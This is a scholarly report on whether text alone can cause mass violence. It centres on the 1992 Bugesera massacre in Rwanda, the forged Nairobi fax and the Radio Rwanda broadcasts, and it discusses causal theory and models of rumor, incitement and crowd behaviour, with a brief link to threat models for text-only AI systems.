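# Historical cases where text alone led to mass violence or state crisis

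## What it means to say that text alone caused violence

Forged documents, hate broadcasts, fabricated intelligence and false rumors have preceded massacres, riots, wars and bank runs. In many of these cases the author only wrote or spoke, and other people did the killing or withdrew the money. Historians, judges and social scientists have tried to work out how much of the harm to attribute to the words. The answer now also matters for judging AI systems that only produce text. In this report, text means words in any medium, including leaflets, radio talks, posts and chat messages. It excludes physical action, money and orders backed by force.

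In March 1992 the Rwandan government, which drew its support largely from the Hutu majority, was at war with the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a mostly Tutsi rebel army. On 3 March the national station, Radio Rwanda, began telling listeners that the Liberal Party, which many Rwandans saw as a Tutsi party, was the RPF's arm inside the country and planned to assassinate Hutu leaders. The story was based on a forged fax attributed to an organization in Nairobi. Investigators could find neither the organization nor the person named as the fax's signatory. The station ran the story four or five times over two days. On the night of 4 March, Hutu in the Bugesera region, south-east of the capital, Kigali, began killing Tutsi, and hundreds died.

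This account follows the evidence in *Prosecutor v. Ferdinand Nahimana, Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza and Hassan Ngeze* (2003), a case before the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda, the United Nations court for the 1994 genocide. The court's findings on Bugesera are best read as history, because it could try only crimes committed in 1994. Its appeals judges later annulled several convictions in the case that rested on events before 1994, according to the news summary *Three Appeals Chamber Hearings During the Week* (2007).

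Accounts differ on whether the broadcast caused the killings. Ferdinand Nahimana, who ran the state information office and ordered the broadcast, blamed a Liberal Party rally on 1 March and the officials who failed to stop the violence. In *Massacres au Rwanda*, published in *Le Monde* that month, Simon (1992) wrote that the text read on air was "partly" at the origin of the killings. François-Xavier Nsanzuwera, a former Kigali prosecutor who had investigated the massacre, testified that few people would have died without the broadcasts and the cover of the extremist newspaper *Kangura*. The judges found that the broadcast was "an additional factor" in the killings.

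### Necessary, sufficient, or an addition

People who say that a text caused violence may mean that it was necessary, so the violence would not have happened without it. They may mean that it was sufficient, so the violence would have happened whatever else was going on. Or they may mean only that it added to the harm, because more people died than otherwise would have, or the killing came sooner or spread further.

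The claim that the text was sufficient to cause the violence is the easiest to reject. Radio Rwanda was a national station, and most of the places where people could hear the bulletin had no massacre that week. The judges found that the forged text did not mention Bugesera, though Human Rights Watch's *Propaganda and Practice* differs on this point. Listeners in Bugesera had to make the connection themselves, and they could because the local Liberal Party leader and the mayor of the main commune were already feuding openly.

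Nsanzuwera's testimony falls short of a claim of necessity, though it sounds like one. He allowed that some people would have died anyway, and he was speaking of the broadcast and the newspaper cover together. In a 1993 book, he had left out the radio and named the *Kangura* cover and the manipulation of seasonal workers as the main causes. The judges did not take the omission to mean that the radio had played no part, which seems fair. Still, it counts against the claim that the killings depended on the radio.

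"Necessary" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to one particular text or to some text of the same kind. Human Rights Watch records that before a massacre in the commune of Kibilira in October 1990, local officials told people face to face that Tutsi planned to exterminate the Hutu. So the forged Nairobi fax was not necessary for a massacre of this sort, though a false accusation of some kind may well have been.

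Nahimana's defence also wrongly assumes that if the rally caused the killings, the radio did not. The philosopher J. L. Mackie explained why this does not follow, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) illustrates his argument with a house fire. A short-circuit burns the house down only if there is also oxygen in the air and no sprinkler system. An arsonist with petrol could also have burned it down. In the simplest notation, the fire (E) occurs if and only if (C1 and C2) or D, where C1 is the short-circuit, C2 is the other conditions it needs, and D is the arson. The short-circuit was not enough by itself, and the house could have burned without it, but it was an indispensable part of the set of conditions that actually caused the fire. Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but non-redundant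 part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

Most texts in the history of violence are at best causes of this kind. C1 would be the broadcast, and C2 would be the war, the feud, the armed men and the absent police. Route D might be a whispering campaign by officials, as in Kibilira. A cause can also be necessary without being sufficient. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* gives the example of tuberculosis, which requires the bacterium but is never caused by the bacterium alone.

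### Putting a number on the difference

The counterfactual effect of a text is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. The attributable share is the part of the total harm that a study assigns to the text. In a hypothetical case where 300 people died and 200 would have died without the text, the counterfactual effect is 100 deaths and the attributable share is one third.

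Epidemiologists have used such shares for a long time and know their traps. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, gives the formula for a disease D:

(P(D) − P(D | unexposed)) / P(D)

The population attributable fraction is the difference between the risk in the whole population and the risk among unexposed people, divided by the risk in the whole population. For a hate broadcast, "exposed" might mean living within range of the transmitter.

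When the share of violence due to each cause is estimated separately, the shares usually add up to more than 100 percent. *The causal pie model* (Wensink, Westendorp and Baudisch, 2014) illustrates this with an example from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman. A lamp needs a bulb, a wire, a switch in the right position, a grid and a power source to shine. Because it would go dark without any one of them, each is fully responsible for the light, and the total comes to 500 percent. Similarly, if a study attributes a tenth of the killings to a radio station, a militia could still be responsible for all of them, including that tenth.

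The share also depends on which causes vary in the place under study. Wensink and colleagues give the example of phenylketonuria, a metabolic disease of people who have a certain mutation and eat a certain amino acid. Everybody eats the amino acid, so genes explain all the variation in who falls ill. If everyone had the mutation and diets differed, diet would explain all of it, although the disease would work in the same way. By the same logic, radio will seem to explain the violence where militias are everywhere but the signal is patchy, and militias will seem to explain it where everyone can hear the radio but only some districts have a militia.

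A text can cause violence even if something else would have caused the same harm without it. The standard example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), has two assassins taking aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him, and the other, seeing this, holds back. The first assassin caused the death, though the dictator would have died without her. Bugesera may be a similar case. A witness told the international commission of inquiry behind FIDH (1993), a report published by the International Federation for Human Rights, that his superiors in a Kigali death squad had decided on the attack. If he was right, the planners could probably have found another pretext had the fax failed. The broadcast would then have a small counterfactual effect, even if fear of the invented plot drove many of the attackers. Levine notes the same gap in medicine,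 where the attributable fraction is usually well below the proportion of cases in which the exposure played a part.

A counterfactual must also specify what replaces the text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* discusses a defendant who destroys a life preserver on a tug before a crewman falls overboard and drowns. Whether the crewman would have lived depends on what one imagines in place of the defendant's act, and on whether anyone would have thrown the life preserver in time. For Radio Rwanda, "without the broadcast" could mean silence, an accurate bulletin about the feud, or the same story spread by leaflet, and each alternative gives a different death toll.

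Finally, many texts only raise the odds of violence. The philosopher David Lewis, who put forward the best-known counterfactual theory, held that an event can be a cause if the chance of the outcome would have been much lower without it. This definition suits riots and bank runs, but we can't tell from a single riot how likely it was.

### Why every text needs a relay

The people, institutions or machines that turn a text into action form a relay between its author and its victims. The Nairobi fax had a long relay. Thomas Kamilindi, a journalist at the station, testified that the editors had decided not to use the fax because they could not authenticate it, and the ICTR judges found that Nahimana overruled the editors. In Bugesera, local officials directed attackers, party militiamen joined in, and soldiers disarmed Tutsi who tried to defend themselves. *Dès 1990, la dénonciation des dérives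 extrémistes et de leurs conséquences* (Chrétien, Dupaquier and colleagues, 2001) reports that within a week Belgian and French newspapers blamed both the false communiqué and the connivance of local authorities.

To say that text alone caused violence means that the author contributed only words. Other people still had to relay the text, as they did with the Nairobi fax, and do the killing. The forger of that fax seems to fit this definition, though nobody has established who it was. Investigators found that the fax "from Nairobi" and the covering communiqué from Kigali came from the same typewriter. If the forger worked in a government office, they may have contributed more than words, and "text alone" would describe the fax better than its author.

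Not everything a relay does is an effect of the text. Some of the attackers told the FIDH commission that they took part because others threatened to kill them if they refused, so those acts count as effects of force.

An author may still be responsible for violence that the killers freely chose to commit. In common-law courts, a later person's free and intentional act can break the causal chain, but only if, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that person acted independently of any motive the first person supplied. A false warning of coming murder supplies such a motive. Hutu arrested for the Bugesera killings said they had killed to avoid being killed, as both the radio and the authorities had led them to expect they would be.

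An output-only system is an AI that can answer in text but cannot itself run code, move money or operate machines. Some people think such a system is safe because a human has to read what it writes, believe it and act on it, and can refuse. On this view, a threat model (a statement of who or what could cause harm, by which routes, and which routes are assumed to be closed) may treat the route from text to physical harm as closed, or at least as well guarded by human judgment.

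### Four types of case, and the ones nobody counts

The historical cases fall into four types.

- A forgery is a text that falsely claims a particular author or origin.
- Incitement consists of words that call on others to commit violence, whether or not they obey.
- Fabricated intelligence is an invented report of a threat or a plot that reaches people with the power to act on it, such as ministers or commanders.
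- A rumor is an unverified claim that passes from person to person.

Real cases can combine forgery, false intelligence and incitement. The Nairobi fax was a forgery containing made-up intelligence about a plot. At the same time, a leaflet against the local Liberal leader was circulating in Bugesera. It ended with the words "they must not escape us", which is at least close to incitement.

Incitement to genocide is a crime even if no genocide follows, so prosecutors need not show that the speech moved anyone to kill, as the legal scholar Susan Benesch points out. A conviction is therefore not in itself evidence that the speech caused violence. In *Inciting Genocide with Words*, Wilson (2015) criticizes the Rwanda tribunal's judges for making strong causal claims anyway. He wants courts to use the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between the force of an utterance, such as urging or ordering,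 and its consequences.

All four types suffer from selection bias, because people remember these texts for the violence that followed. If forgers put out a thousand false warnings and five precede a massacre, a historian who studies only those five will find a text before the violence every time and learn nothing about the other 995. Nahimana told an interviewer that many leaflets were going around Rwanda in early 1992, and most of them appear in no history. Human Rights Watch also describes communities where officials tried to start attacks, but people showed no enthusiasm even for looting and "the attacks went no further".

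Careful study of a famous case can still show what its text did there, but not how dangerous the next forged fax is, because that depends on how many similar forgeries had no effect. The bias can also hide why some texts led to violence. If failed texts read much like successful ones, the difference lay in how they were passed on or in the circumstances, and only a comparison with the failures would reveal it. There are probably some errors in the other direction too, since a whispered rumor leaves no transcript and historians may miss the words behind a massacre.

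### Four questions for every case

Whether text alone caused violence depends partly on who relayed it. A director who overrules his editors plays a different role from a crowd in a market. People who relay a text and have plans of their own might have acted on a different text, or without one.

The more that was already under way before a broadcast, the harder it is to attribute a large share of the deaths to any single broadcast. In Bugesera, the mayor had ordered the arrest of young Tutsi men from October 1991 and had denounced the Liberal leader at the market that November. Mines had gone off in the area in the weeks after that.

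Cases differ in how quickly a correction came, whether as a denial of the text or as police who arrived before people acted on it. The FIDH commission noticed that the first day of an attack often brought only looting, arson and the slaughter of cattle, and that attackers began killing people on the second day if nobody stepped in. In the communes of Kayove and Mutura, the mayors called the gendarmes quickly, and the damage stayed limited. Bugesera's main commune was less than an hour by road from Kigali. The authorities there knew of the attacks by the night of 6 March, but the attacks went on until the 9th.

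To say that a text caused violence is to make a claim about what would have happened without it. That can't be observed, and the best substitute is a similar place that the text did not reach. Bugesera in March 1992 has no such comparison, because no other commune had the same mayor and the same feud but no radio.

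## Theory: how words can lead groups to act

Even where no comparison exists, as in Bugesera, a historian with a theory of how words get people to act knows what to look for. One example is whether the killers believed the story or only noticed that the authorities were spreading it. Social scientists have described at least five mechanisms. Several can operate in the same massacre, and some work even on people who doubt the text.

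### Belief, and five reports of the same thing

People may hear a claim, believe it a little more, and act on the new belief. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the change for a rational listener. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the people across the valley are planning an attack, and a neighbor tells her that they are. She thinks she would be three times as likely to hear this if it were true as if it were false. Her odds were 1 to 99, and the report triples them to 3 to 99, a probability of about 3 percent.

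Four more neighbors then tell her the same thing. If she treats the five reports as independent, she triples her odds for each one, reaching 243 to 99, or about 71 percent. If she knows that all five neighbors heard the same bulletin, the last four reports add nothing and she stays at 3 percent. Her estimate therefore depends on whether she can recognize copies, which gets harder with every retelling that drops the source.

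### Who gains from a false story, and who checks it

*The Political Economy of Hatred*, by the economist Edward Glaeser (2004), models where hateful stories come from. In the model, voters may hear a warning that an out-group is dangerous. If the group is dangerous, every voter hears a warning. If it is harmless, voters hear one only when a politician sends a false warning, and they can't easily tell who sent it. Glaeser's example is the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery alleging a Jewish conspiracy for world domination. It was far from obvious to readers who had written it.

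Write θ for the probability, before any warning, that the group is dangerous, and φ for the probability that a politician would send a false warning about a harmless group. A voter who hears the warning then believes that the group is dangerous with probability

θ / (θ + φ(1 − θ))

If θ is 1 percent and φ is one third, the result is 3 percent, as in the valley, because a warning is again three times as likely when the danger is real.

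The voter can pay a cost, s, to find out whether the warning is true. She can also protect herself at a cost, r, by avoiding the group's shops, say, or moving to a segregated neighborhood. Glaeser assumes that the danger is grave enough for self-protection to look worthwhile to anyone who hasn't checked. Checking then has only one private benefit, which is that it may spare her a pointless precaution. So she checks only if s is less than r multiplied by the probability that the story is false:

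s < r × φ(1 − θ) / (θ + φ(1 − θ))

In the example, the right-hand side is about 97 percent of r. A shopkeeper with many customers in the out-group would lose a lot by shunning them, so he checks whether the story is true. Someone who never deals with the group loses almost nothing by continuing to avoid it, so she doesn't check, even though she thinks the story is 97 percent likely to be false. Voting gives her no reason to check either, since her one vote won't decide the election. This is probably the model's most useful result, because it explains how a story can do damage among people who mostly doubt it.

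Politicians supply the stories when fear of the group helps them. In the model, voters who fear a group want it to have fewer resources, so they favour the candidate who would leave it poorer. Opponents of redistribution therefore gain when voters hate a poor minority, and supporters gain when voters hate a rich one. Glaeser uses this to explain the rise of anti-black hatred in the American South. The Populists of the 1880s proposed redistribution that would have helped black Southerners, and their opponents responded by stirring up racial hatred. Once left-wing Southern politicians also adopted segregation, the stories won fewer votes and racial demagoguery declined.

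In Glaeser's model, groups that cannot vote are the most attractive targets because they can't punish a politician at the polls. Technology that makes stories easier to spread also increases hatred, even though voters respond by trusting warnings less. But the same technology may make stories easier to check, and Glaeser leaves the net effect to empirical work.

The model has limits as an account of violence. Its voters shun people and vote against them, but they never attack anyone. The abstract of the published version, Glaeser (2005), attributes the power of hateful stories to repetition rather than truth, but listeners in the basic model hear only one warning. Repetition may work through forgetting. Glaeser mentions that voters can forget where a story came from, and they may then count the same story twice.

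### Waiting for others

A person who believes a rumor may still stay at home if she expects to be alone in the street. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must join a riot before she will. Thresholds vary from person to person, and people have them partly because each rioter is less likely to be arrested in a bigger crowd.

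Granovetter imagines 100 people milling around in a square. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, nobody joins the first rioter and the riot ends with one person. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost the same.

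In general, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share rioting at time t. Then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

If 60 percent are rioting now, the share rioting at the next step is the share with thresholds of 60 percent or less. The process stops when the share rioting, r, equals F(r), the share with thresholds of r or less.

Granovetter takes the thresholds as given, but a text could change them. Suppose a leaflet makes one person in the second crowd slightly angrier, lowering his threshold from 2 to 1. The square now has 100 rioters instead of one. In a third crowd, where nobody has a threshold of 1 or 2, a leaflet that lowers one person's threshold from 3 to 2 adds no rioters. If crowds work this way, there may be no difference in wording between leaflets that start riots and leaflets that don't.

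Real people are less exact, however, and this weakens the example. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, gave each person some chance of acting before reaching his threshold, or of failing to act after it. The probability is

1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

where T is the threshold, L is the percentage already active, and a larger m means less randomness. At m = 0.2, one of the values they used, a person with threshold 2 who sees one rioter among 100 joins with a probability of 45 percent at each step. The missing person no longer stops the riot for long. Macy and Evtushenko found that a little randomness of this sort made outcomes less sensitive to gaps in the crowd and so more predictable. A crowd that was nearly ready to riot would then probably have done so without the leaflet. They also point out that Granovetter's original work contained no empirical test.

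A text can also help people coordinate by changing what they expect of each other, even if it makes no one angrier. For this reason, the political scientist Michael Chwe has emphasized common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If 100 people each get a private letter about a planned protest, each knows what it says but not who else received one. If they hear the same words on the radio, each can assume that the others heard them too. A national broadcast of the Nairobi fax could therefore create common knowledge that a privately sent copy could not, even among listeners who thought the fax was nonsense.

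*The Power of Whispers*, by Chen, Lu and Suen, models a related effect in revolts against a regime. A rumor gives people a public topic, and they compare what each privately knows. In the model, a rumor against the regime can mobilize more people when they can discuss whether it is true than when they can't, and sometimes more than if everyone fully believed it. Skeptical discussion therefore doesn't always prevent a revolt, though an extreme rumor can discourage people from joining one.

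### Permission

In 1994 the Rwandan station RTLM called on its Hutu listeners to exterminate the Tutsi. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) tries to measure how much violence the station added, but first sets out what a rational listener could learn from it. One lesson was that the government would not punish people for killing Tutsi or taking their property. Even a listener who felt no hatred or fear could find that useful. In one interview quoted in the paper, a killer recalls piling up looted sheet metal and adds, "The taxmen ignored us."

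RTLM also told Hutu that anyone who refused to take part would count as an accomplice of the enemy, and militias and soldiers killed thousands of Hutu who opposed the campaign. Force backed this threat, so its effects can't be attributed to text alone.

Donald Horowitz, in *Group Loyalty and Ethnic Violence*, a talk on his study of deadly ethnic riots, describes approval from political authorities or social superiors as a green light for rioters. Rioters sometimes misread the signals. In Burma in 1930, they thought the British would not mind if they killed Indians, because the British plainly disliked the Indian nationalist movement. In Delhi in 1984, after the assassination of Indira Gandhi, television showed her lying in state while a crowd chanted "blood for blood", and many viewers concluded that Sikhs were acceptable targets.

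An audience can therefore infer permission whether or not anyone in power grants it, so the apparent author of a text matters a great deal. An anonymous leaflet doesn't show that its author can hold back the police, but a forgery in a minister's name can seem to convey permission that the minister never gave, at least until he denies it.

### Fear of attack

A false warning can make killers see their own attack as self-defense. Horowitz sums up the reasoning as "If we don't stop them, they will kill us." *Lethal Ethnic Riots* (2003), a United States Institute of Peace report on his findings and another scholar's, gives two nearly identical examples of rumors about armies that did not exist. The rumor in Sri Lanka was that a Tamil army was coming to invade the south, and the rumor in northern Nigeria was that an Ibo army was coming north.

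People may act on warnings like these without believing them very much. In *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete compare the harm from disbelieving something true with the harm from believing something false. Someone who disbelieves a true warning of murder can be killed, while someone who believes a false one may lose a night's sleep. The woman in the valley, who gives the warning a 3 percent chance of being true, should take precautions if she considers an attack on her unprepared family more than 34 times as bad as the trouble of preparing, as she surely does.

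A villager who believes a false report that the village across the valley is about to attack could flee, hide or send for the police. Attacking first makes sense as a precaution only if she also thinks the others will strike whatever she does and nobody will come to stop them. If her village arms itself, the other village may notice and do the same, and the false report will begin to look true.

According to USIP, Horowitz found that these rumors often accuse the target group of exactly what the crowd is about to do. Propagandists have used the same reversal on purpose, a technique known as "accusation in a mirror".

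### The one reader who acts

A text can be harmless to almost everyone who reads it and still move one person to kill. If it has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so for any given reader, and a million people read it, the chance that at least one of them acts is about 63 percent. A psychologist who tested the same text on 2,000 volunteers would have about one chance in 500 of seeing the effect, and would reasonably report that the text had no effect on the average reader.

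Macy and Evtushenko's concept of spontaneous instigation is the closest thing to a formal treatment. In Granovetter's version of the model, a group never acts if no one is willing to go first, no matter how willing its members are to go second. With a little randomness, someone eventually starts anyway. At m = 0.2, a person who would normally wait for 30 percent of the group acts alone about once in 400 steps. In a group of 100 such people, the chance that someone starts at any given step is 22 percent, and in a group of 1,000 it is 92 percent. One person starting doesn't mean a riot will follow, but Macy and Evtushenko found that these effects of chance became much stronger as groups grew.

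They treat the early mover's act as noise, whereas here a text sets him off. The comparison also shows why it is hard to blame the text. Even if he carried it in his pocket, a man so close to violence might otherwise have acted on the next thing he read.

### Does the rumor do any work?

The 2022 chapter *Do Cultural Misbeliefs Cause Costly Behavior?* describes a common fear that people do harmful things because of false beliefs they pick up from rumors and conspiracy theories. The French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks the order is usually the reverse. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people are not gullible, and that rumors before a riot mainly justify violence the rioters already wanted.

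Part of his argument is evolutionary. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he explained that communication lasts only if listeners benefit from it on average. Listeners who believed everything would do so badly that their descendants would evolve to stop listening. Humans instead evolved what he calls open vigilance. We can accept a great deal of information from others because we check both what they say and whether we can trust them.

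Mercier also draws on the record of propaganda. In her review of his book, Harkness (2020) reports his view that demagogues have mostly succeeded by appealing to ideas people already held or by repression, and that propaganda has served more to signal power than to persuade. This view is very close to the permission mechanism. Mercier can therefore accept that RTLM mattered while denying that it persuaded its listeners to hate anyone.

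His third argument is that believers don't treat a claim as they would treat a danger they had seen for themselves. Mercier told 80,000 Hours that an employee who has seen real evidence that his bosses are up to something terrible is afraid and keeps quiet, while people who say the CIA organized the 9/11 attacks say so loudly and show no fear of the CIA. By the same reasoning, people who really thought an army was coming would run.

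Horowitz's own evidence supports Mercier here. The rioters Horowitz studied chose their victims carefully and attacked when the targets were unprotected, which is odd behavior for people who think they face a superior enemy. He also told the USIP audience that he knew of no riot in which more attackers than targets died.

Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* objects that the failures of modern mass propaganda reveal little about how our abilities to persuade and deceive evolved, since our ancestors had no mass media. A village rumor comes from someone the listener knows, such as a cousin, and Mercier agrees that people listen to those they know. In *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, he attributes wild rumors to "bugs in otherwise well-functioning cognitive mechanisms", and mistaking five copies of one rumor for five independent witnesses would be such a bug. His argument also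 doesn't cover the rare reader who acts on a text, since one unusual person can do so however vigilant everyone else is.

Horowitz treats rumor as a regular part of how riots develop. His book *The Deadly Ethnic Riot* (2001) covers about 150 riots in some 50 countries, and about 50 control cases in which a riot might have broken out but didn't. He defines a deadly ethnic riot as a sudden, lethal attack by civilians of one ethnic group on civilians of another. According to USIP, he thinks four conditions best explain such riots: hostility between the groups, outrage at some event, a strong sense that killing is justified, and a low risk of punishment or resistance. Rumors of aggression by the target group are "nearly universal" beforehand. They exaggerate, reporting an injury in a fight as a death or one death as many, and they supply much of the justification for killing.

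Yet Horowitz and Mercier agree more than this suggests. "There is already a demand for violence," Horowitz said in his talk, and he thinks why ordinary people believe a rumor matters more than who started it. They seem to disagree about whether a justification is hard to find. In Horowitz's account, rioters want to do the right thing and need to feel that they are doing it. He argues that deadly riots died out in Northern Ireland because people there stopped approving of them, although the conflict continued. If Mercier is right, people who want violence can always find some story to excuse it.

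Both views predict a rumor before almost every riot, so finding one can't settle which is right. It would help to know how often the same rumors spread in the 50 places where no riot followed. A better test would compare tense towns with similar hostility and policing that all hear the rumor, where a trusted correction reaches only some of them, by chance, before anyone has acted. Mercier would be right if the corrected towns had just as many riots, perhaps after a new rumor had replaced the old one. Fewer riots in those towns would mean that the rumor had helped cause the violence.

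*Misinformation and Support for Vigilantism* reports the nearest thing to such a test, a pair of in-person experiments in Punjab, Pakistan, and Uttar Pradesh, India, where false rumors have preceded mob attacks on minorities. Correcting rumors reduced support for vigilante violence and made people more willing to hold the attackers accountable. It worked at least as well among people who already distrusted the other group. This counts against Mercier's view, since those people should be the least willing to give up a convenient excuse. Information about how the state and political elites behaved did not always change attitudes, which is mildly surprising if permission matters as much as Horowitz thinks. But the experiments measured approval, and most people who approve of a lynching never join one, so Mercier could still be right about the few who do.

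## Archival cases: texts that preceded mass killing

Unlike experiments such as those in Punjab and Uttar Pradesh, which measure what people approve of, archives hold evidence about people who went on to kill. Historians can often trace documents to establish who wrote a text, who passed it on and whether it arrived before the violence. Sometimes they can rule out a text as a cause because the killing had already begun or the killers never came across it. In other cases, they can't test whether the killing would have happened without the text. The attackers' own explanations are limited evidence, because people under arrest have an incentive to say that they acted out of fear of what they heard on the radio.

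The surviving documents probably make texts look more important than they were. Leaflets and broadcasts are public, so people remember them and keep copies. Officials who order a massacre tend to give the order orally or destroy the written record.

### Bugesera, March 1992

Bugesera consisted of three communes on the border with Burundi and had a large army training camp at Gako. Tutsi had settled in the area after the attacks of the 1960s. Hutu from the north-west, President Juvénal Habyarimana's home region, had come more recently in search of land.

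FIDH's *Rapport de la Commission internationale d'enquête* (1993) found that during the mayor's arrests of October 1991, the authorities seized 28 young Tutsi men in two weeks and took them to Gako. All 28 were severely beaten, and eight died or disappeared. At the market in November, the mayor, Fidèle Rwambuka, told the crowd that he was mayor of the Hutu, that the Liberal leader François Gahima was posing as mayor of the Tutsi, and that they would see who was stronger. Two weeks later Hassan Ngeze, the editor of *Kangura*, arrived from Kigali with anti-Tutsi leaflets. According to Human Rights Watch, Ngeze returned several times in late February and early March with more leaflets and with rumors of infiltrators.

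The leaflet against Gahima appeared after the Liberal rally of 1 March. Its author called him a rebel and an assassin. Someone had typed and duplicated it, and the FIDH investigators pointed out that hardly anyone outside government and party offices could make copies. It was reportedly delivered in the commune's pickup truck. Rwambuka told the investigators he knew nothing about the leaflet and looked surprised when they showed him one, but a few minutes later he remembered having seen it.

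Radio Rwanda then broadcast a warning about some twenty Hutu public figures, attributed to a "human rights group" in Nairobi. Human Rights Watch dates all five broadcasts to 3 March. The ICTR judges date them to 3 and 4 March, which is probably right. Kamilindi, the journalist who described the editors' meeting, remembered the tape running at midday and in the evening, then the next morning and at midday. This fits the Belgian Embassy in Kigali's *Troubles sérieux dans le Busegera* (1992), a coded cable of 7 March that mentions two readings on the 3rd. A recorded introduction told listeners that the public press had a duty to bring them this vital information.

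The first attacks came on the night of 4 March, in two sectors of Rwambuka's commune, and spread to the other two communes. The Belgian cable dates the outbreak to the following night, and one survivor remembered midnight on the 6th, perhaps because the violence took days to reach everyone. Another survivor told the FIDH investigators that people in his sector had watched the looting in the next one and hoped it would stay there. Some of his neighbors, seeing it, began looting that night and killing the next day. He lost his wife and four of his children. Seeing others loot unpunished may have influenced these neighbors more than anything on the radio. Bugesera is flat, and people could see the burning houses from a long way off. About 15,000 people fled to churches, schools and health centers.

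Nobody knows how many died. AFP's *Rwanda fighting claims « dozens of lives »* (1992), a dispatch of 9 March, gives an official toll of 20, which one of the agency's sources called far from the truth. By then a human rights committee had 30 identified bodies and estimates that ran to more than 300. Two days later the interior minister put the toll at 60 and the opposition put it at up to 150, Simon reported in *Le Monde*. Nsanzuwera, the former prosecutor, later testified to an official count of at least 300, which left out some of the bodies the killers had thrown into latrines and pits. Amnesty International (1994) also gives about 300, and Kwibuka, Rwanda's genocide commemoration site, gives more than 500. Because the later totals differ by some 200, nobody could calculate the broadcast's share of the deaths very precisely, even if they knew how many it had added.

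Two insiders described an organized operation. Janvier Africa, the death squad witness, said he had helped carry out the attack. According to him, two minibuses and a pickup brought militiamen from three districts of the capital, and the mayor could order equipment such as machetes. A soldier stationed at Gako said that on 8 March army headquarters sent his sector commander a telegram ordering him to supply a company of about 150 men for an operation to kill Tutsi. By his account, the men went out the next day in civilian clothes, with local guides. A uniformed patrol went ahead of them to disarm any Tutsi who had gathered to defend themselves and to assure them that they were safe. Insiders can have their own reasons for talking, but several survivors also described soldiers taking weapons from people who were trying to resist.

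Africa identified the militiamen as Interahamwe, the ruling party's militia. Kwibuka dates the militia's founding to May 1992, two months after the massacre. Either the party was using the militia before it formally existed, or witnesses applied a name that became familiar later.

It is unclear whether the massacre would have happened without the broadcast. The whole country could hear Radio Rwanda, but of the 17 outbreaks of serious violence that Human Rights Watch counts between 1990 and 1993, 14 were in the north-west and another was in Bugesera, where north-western Hutu had settled. In Kibilira in October 1990, where officials spread the rumors themselves, about 300 Tutsi died, according to van Hoven's *Trompe l'Oeuil in Genocide*. One rumor there was that Tutsi had killed a Colonel Serubuga, but he was still alive in March 1992, when the Belgian ambassador telephoned him four times in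 one evening to ask him, by then a top army commander, to protect the Tutsi of Bugesera.

A massacre of roughly the same size therefore took place in Kibilira without a broadcast. But the killings there began only days after the RPF invaded the country, when Hutu residents were probably easy to frighten. In Bugesera, far from the front, the organizers may have needed the radio to produce the same fear. Most likely, the broadcast helped them recruit ordinary residents for an attack they would have attempted anyway.

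Diplomats doubted the fax almost at once. In the cable of 7 March, the Belgian ambassador suspected that anti-Tutsi Rwandans had written it to discredit the Liberals and set off an ethnic catastrophe. Chrétien and colleagues record that Western ambassadors gave Habyarimana a memorandum that month asking for restraint from the national radio. On 9 March the prime minister told a French station that he had reprimanded those responsible for the broadcast. None of this seems to have reached the attackers in time. The historian Alison Des Forges testified to the ICTR that Radio Rwanda was still repeating the warning after the violence had begun.

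Antonia Locatelli, an Italian volunteer who had worked in Bugesera for twenty years, tried to make the truth known by telephoning journalists in Europe. She also confronted the mayor for cutting off the water to thousands of refugees at the Nyamata church. She was shot dead on the evening of 9 March, the day Radio France Internationale interviewed her. A court later sentenced a gendarme to one year in prison for the murder.

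### Accusation in a mirror

Human Rights Watch connects the Bugesera warning with a mimeographed note that its researchers found in the university town of Butare after the 1994 genocide. The anonymous author had studied a 1970 French book on the psychology of advertising and propaganda, and also claimed to have learned from Lenin and Goebbels. Among other things, the author proposed "accusation in a mirror", which meant accusing the enemy of one's own plans so that the public would feel justified in anything it did in self-defense. Human Rights Watch found no proof that Rwandan officials had read the note, though they regularly did what it described.

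Propagandists who use this technique give away their own plans and leave evidence of intent for a future court. The American lawyer Kenneth Marcus (2012) argues in *Accusation in a Mirror* that it works anyway because it makes the coming crime look legitimate, and because audiences who have heard such accusations before learn to take them as a call to arms. Human Rights Watch reports that some Rwandans came to follow the accusations on RTLM to find out what the station's own allies would do next. For listeners who had worked this out, an accusation was closer to an announcement, and a killer could act on it without believing what it said about the enemy.

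Marcus also calls the technique "extraordinarily effective" and an almost invariable sign of approaching genocide. His evidence for this is weaker, because he starts from the Nazi, Serbian and Hutu cases and finds the technique in each. Politicians often accuse their opponents of plotting violence, and he doesn't count the times when no genocide followed.

The Bugesera broadcast was also an imperfect mirror of the massacre that followed. It alleged a plot to assassinate about twenty prominent people, while the victims of the massacre were mostly villagers. A closer match is a newspaper's claim in September 1991 that Tutsi wanted to throw Hutu into the Nyabarongo river, which the politician Léon Mugesera turned into a threat against Tutsi in a speech the following year. After the Bugesera massacre, an official inquiry also reversed the blame by listing eight possible causes, all of them real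 or supposed acts by Tutsi against Hutu.

### *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*

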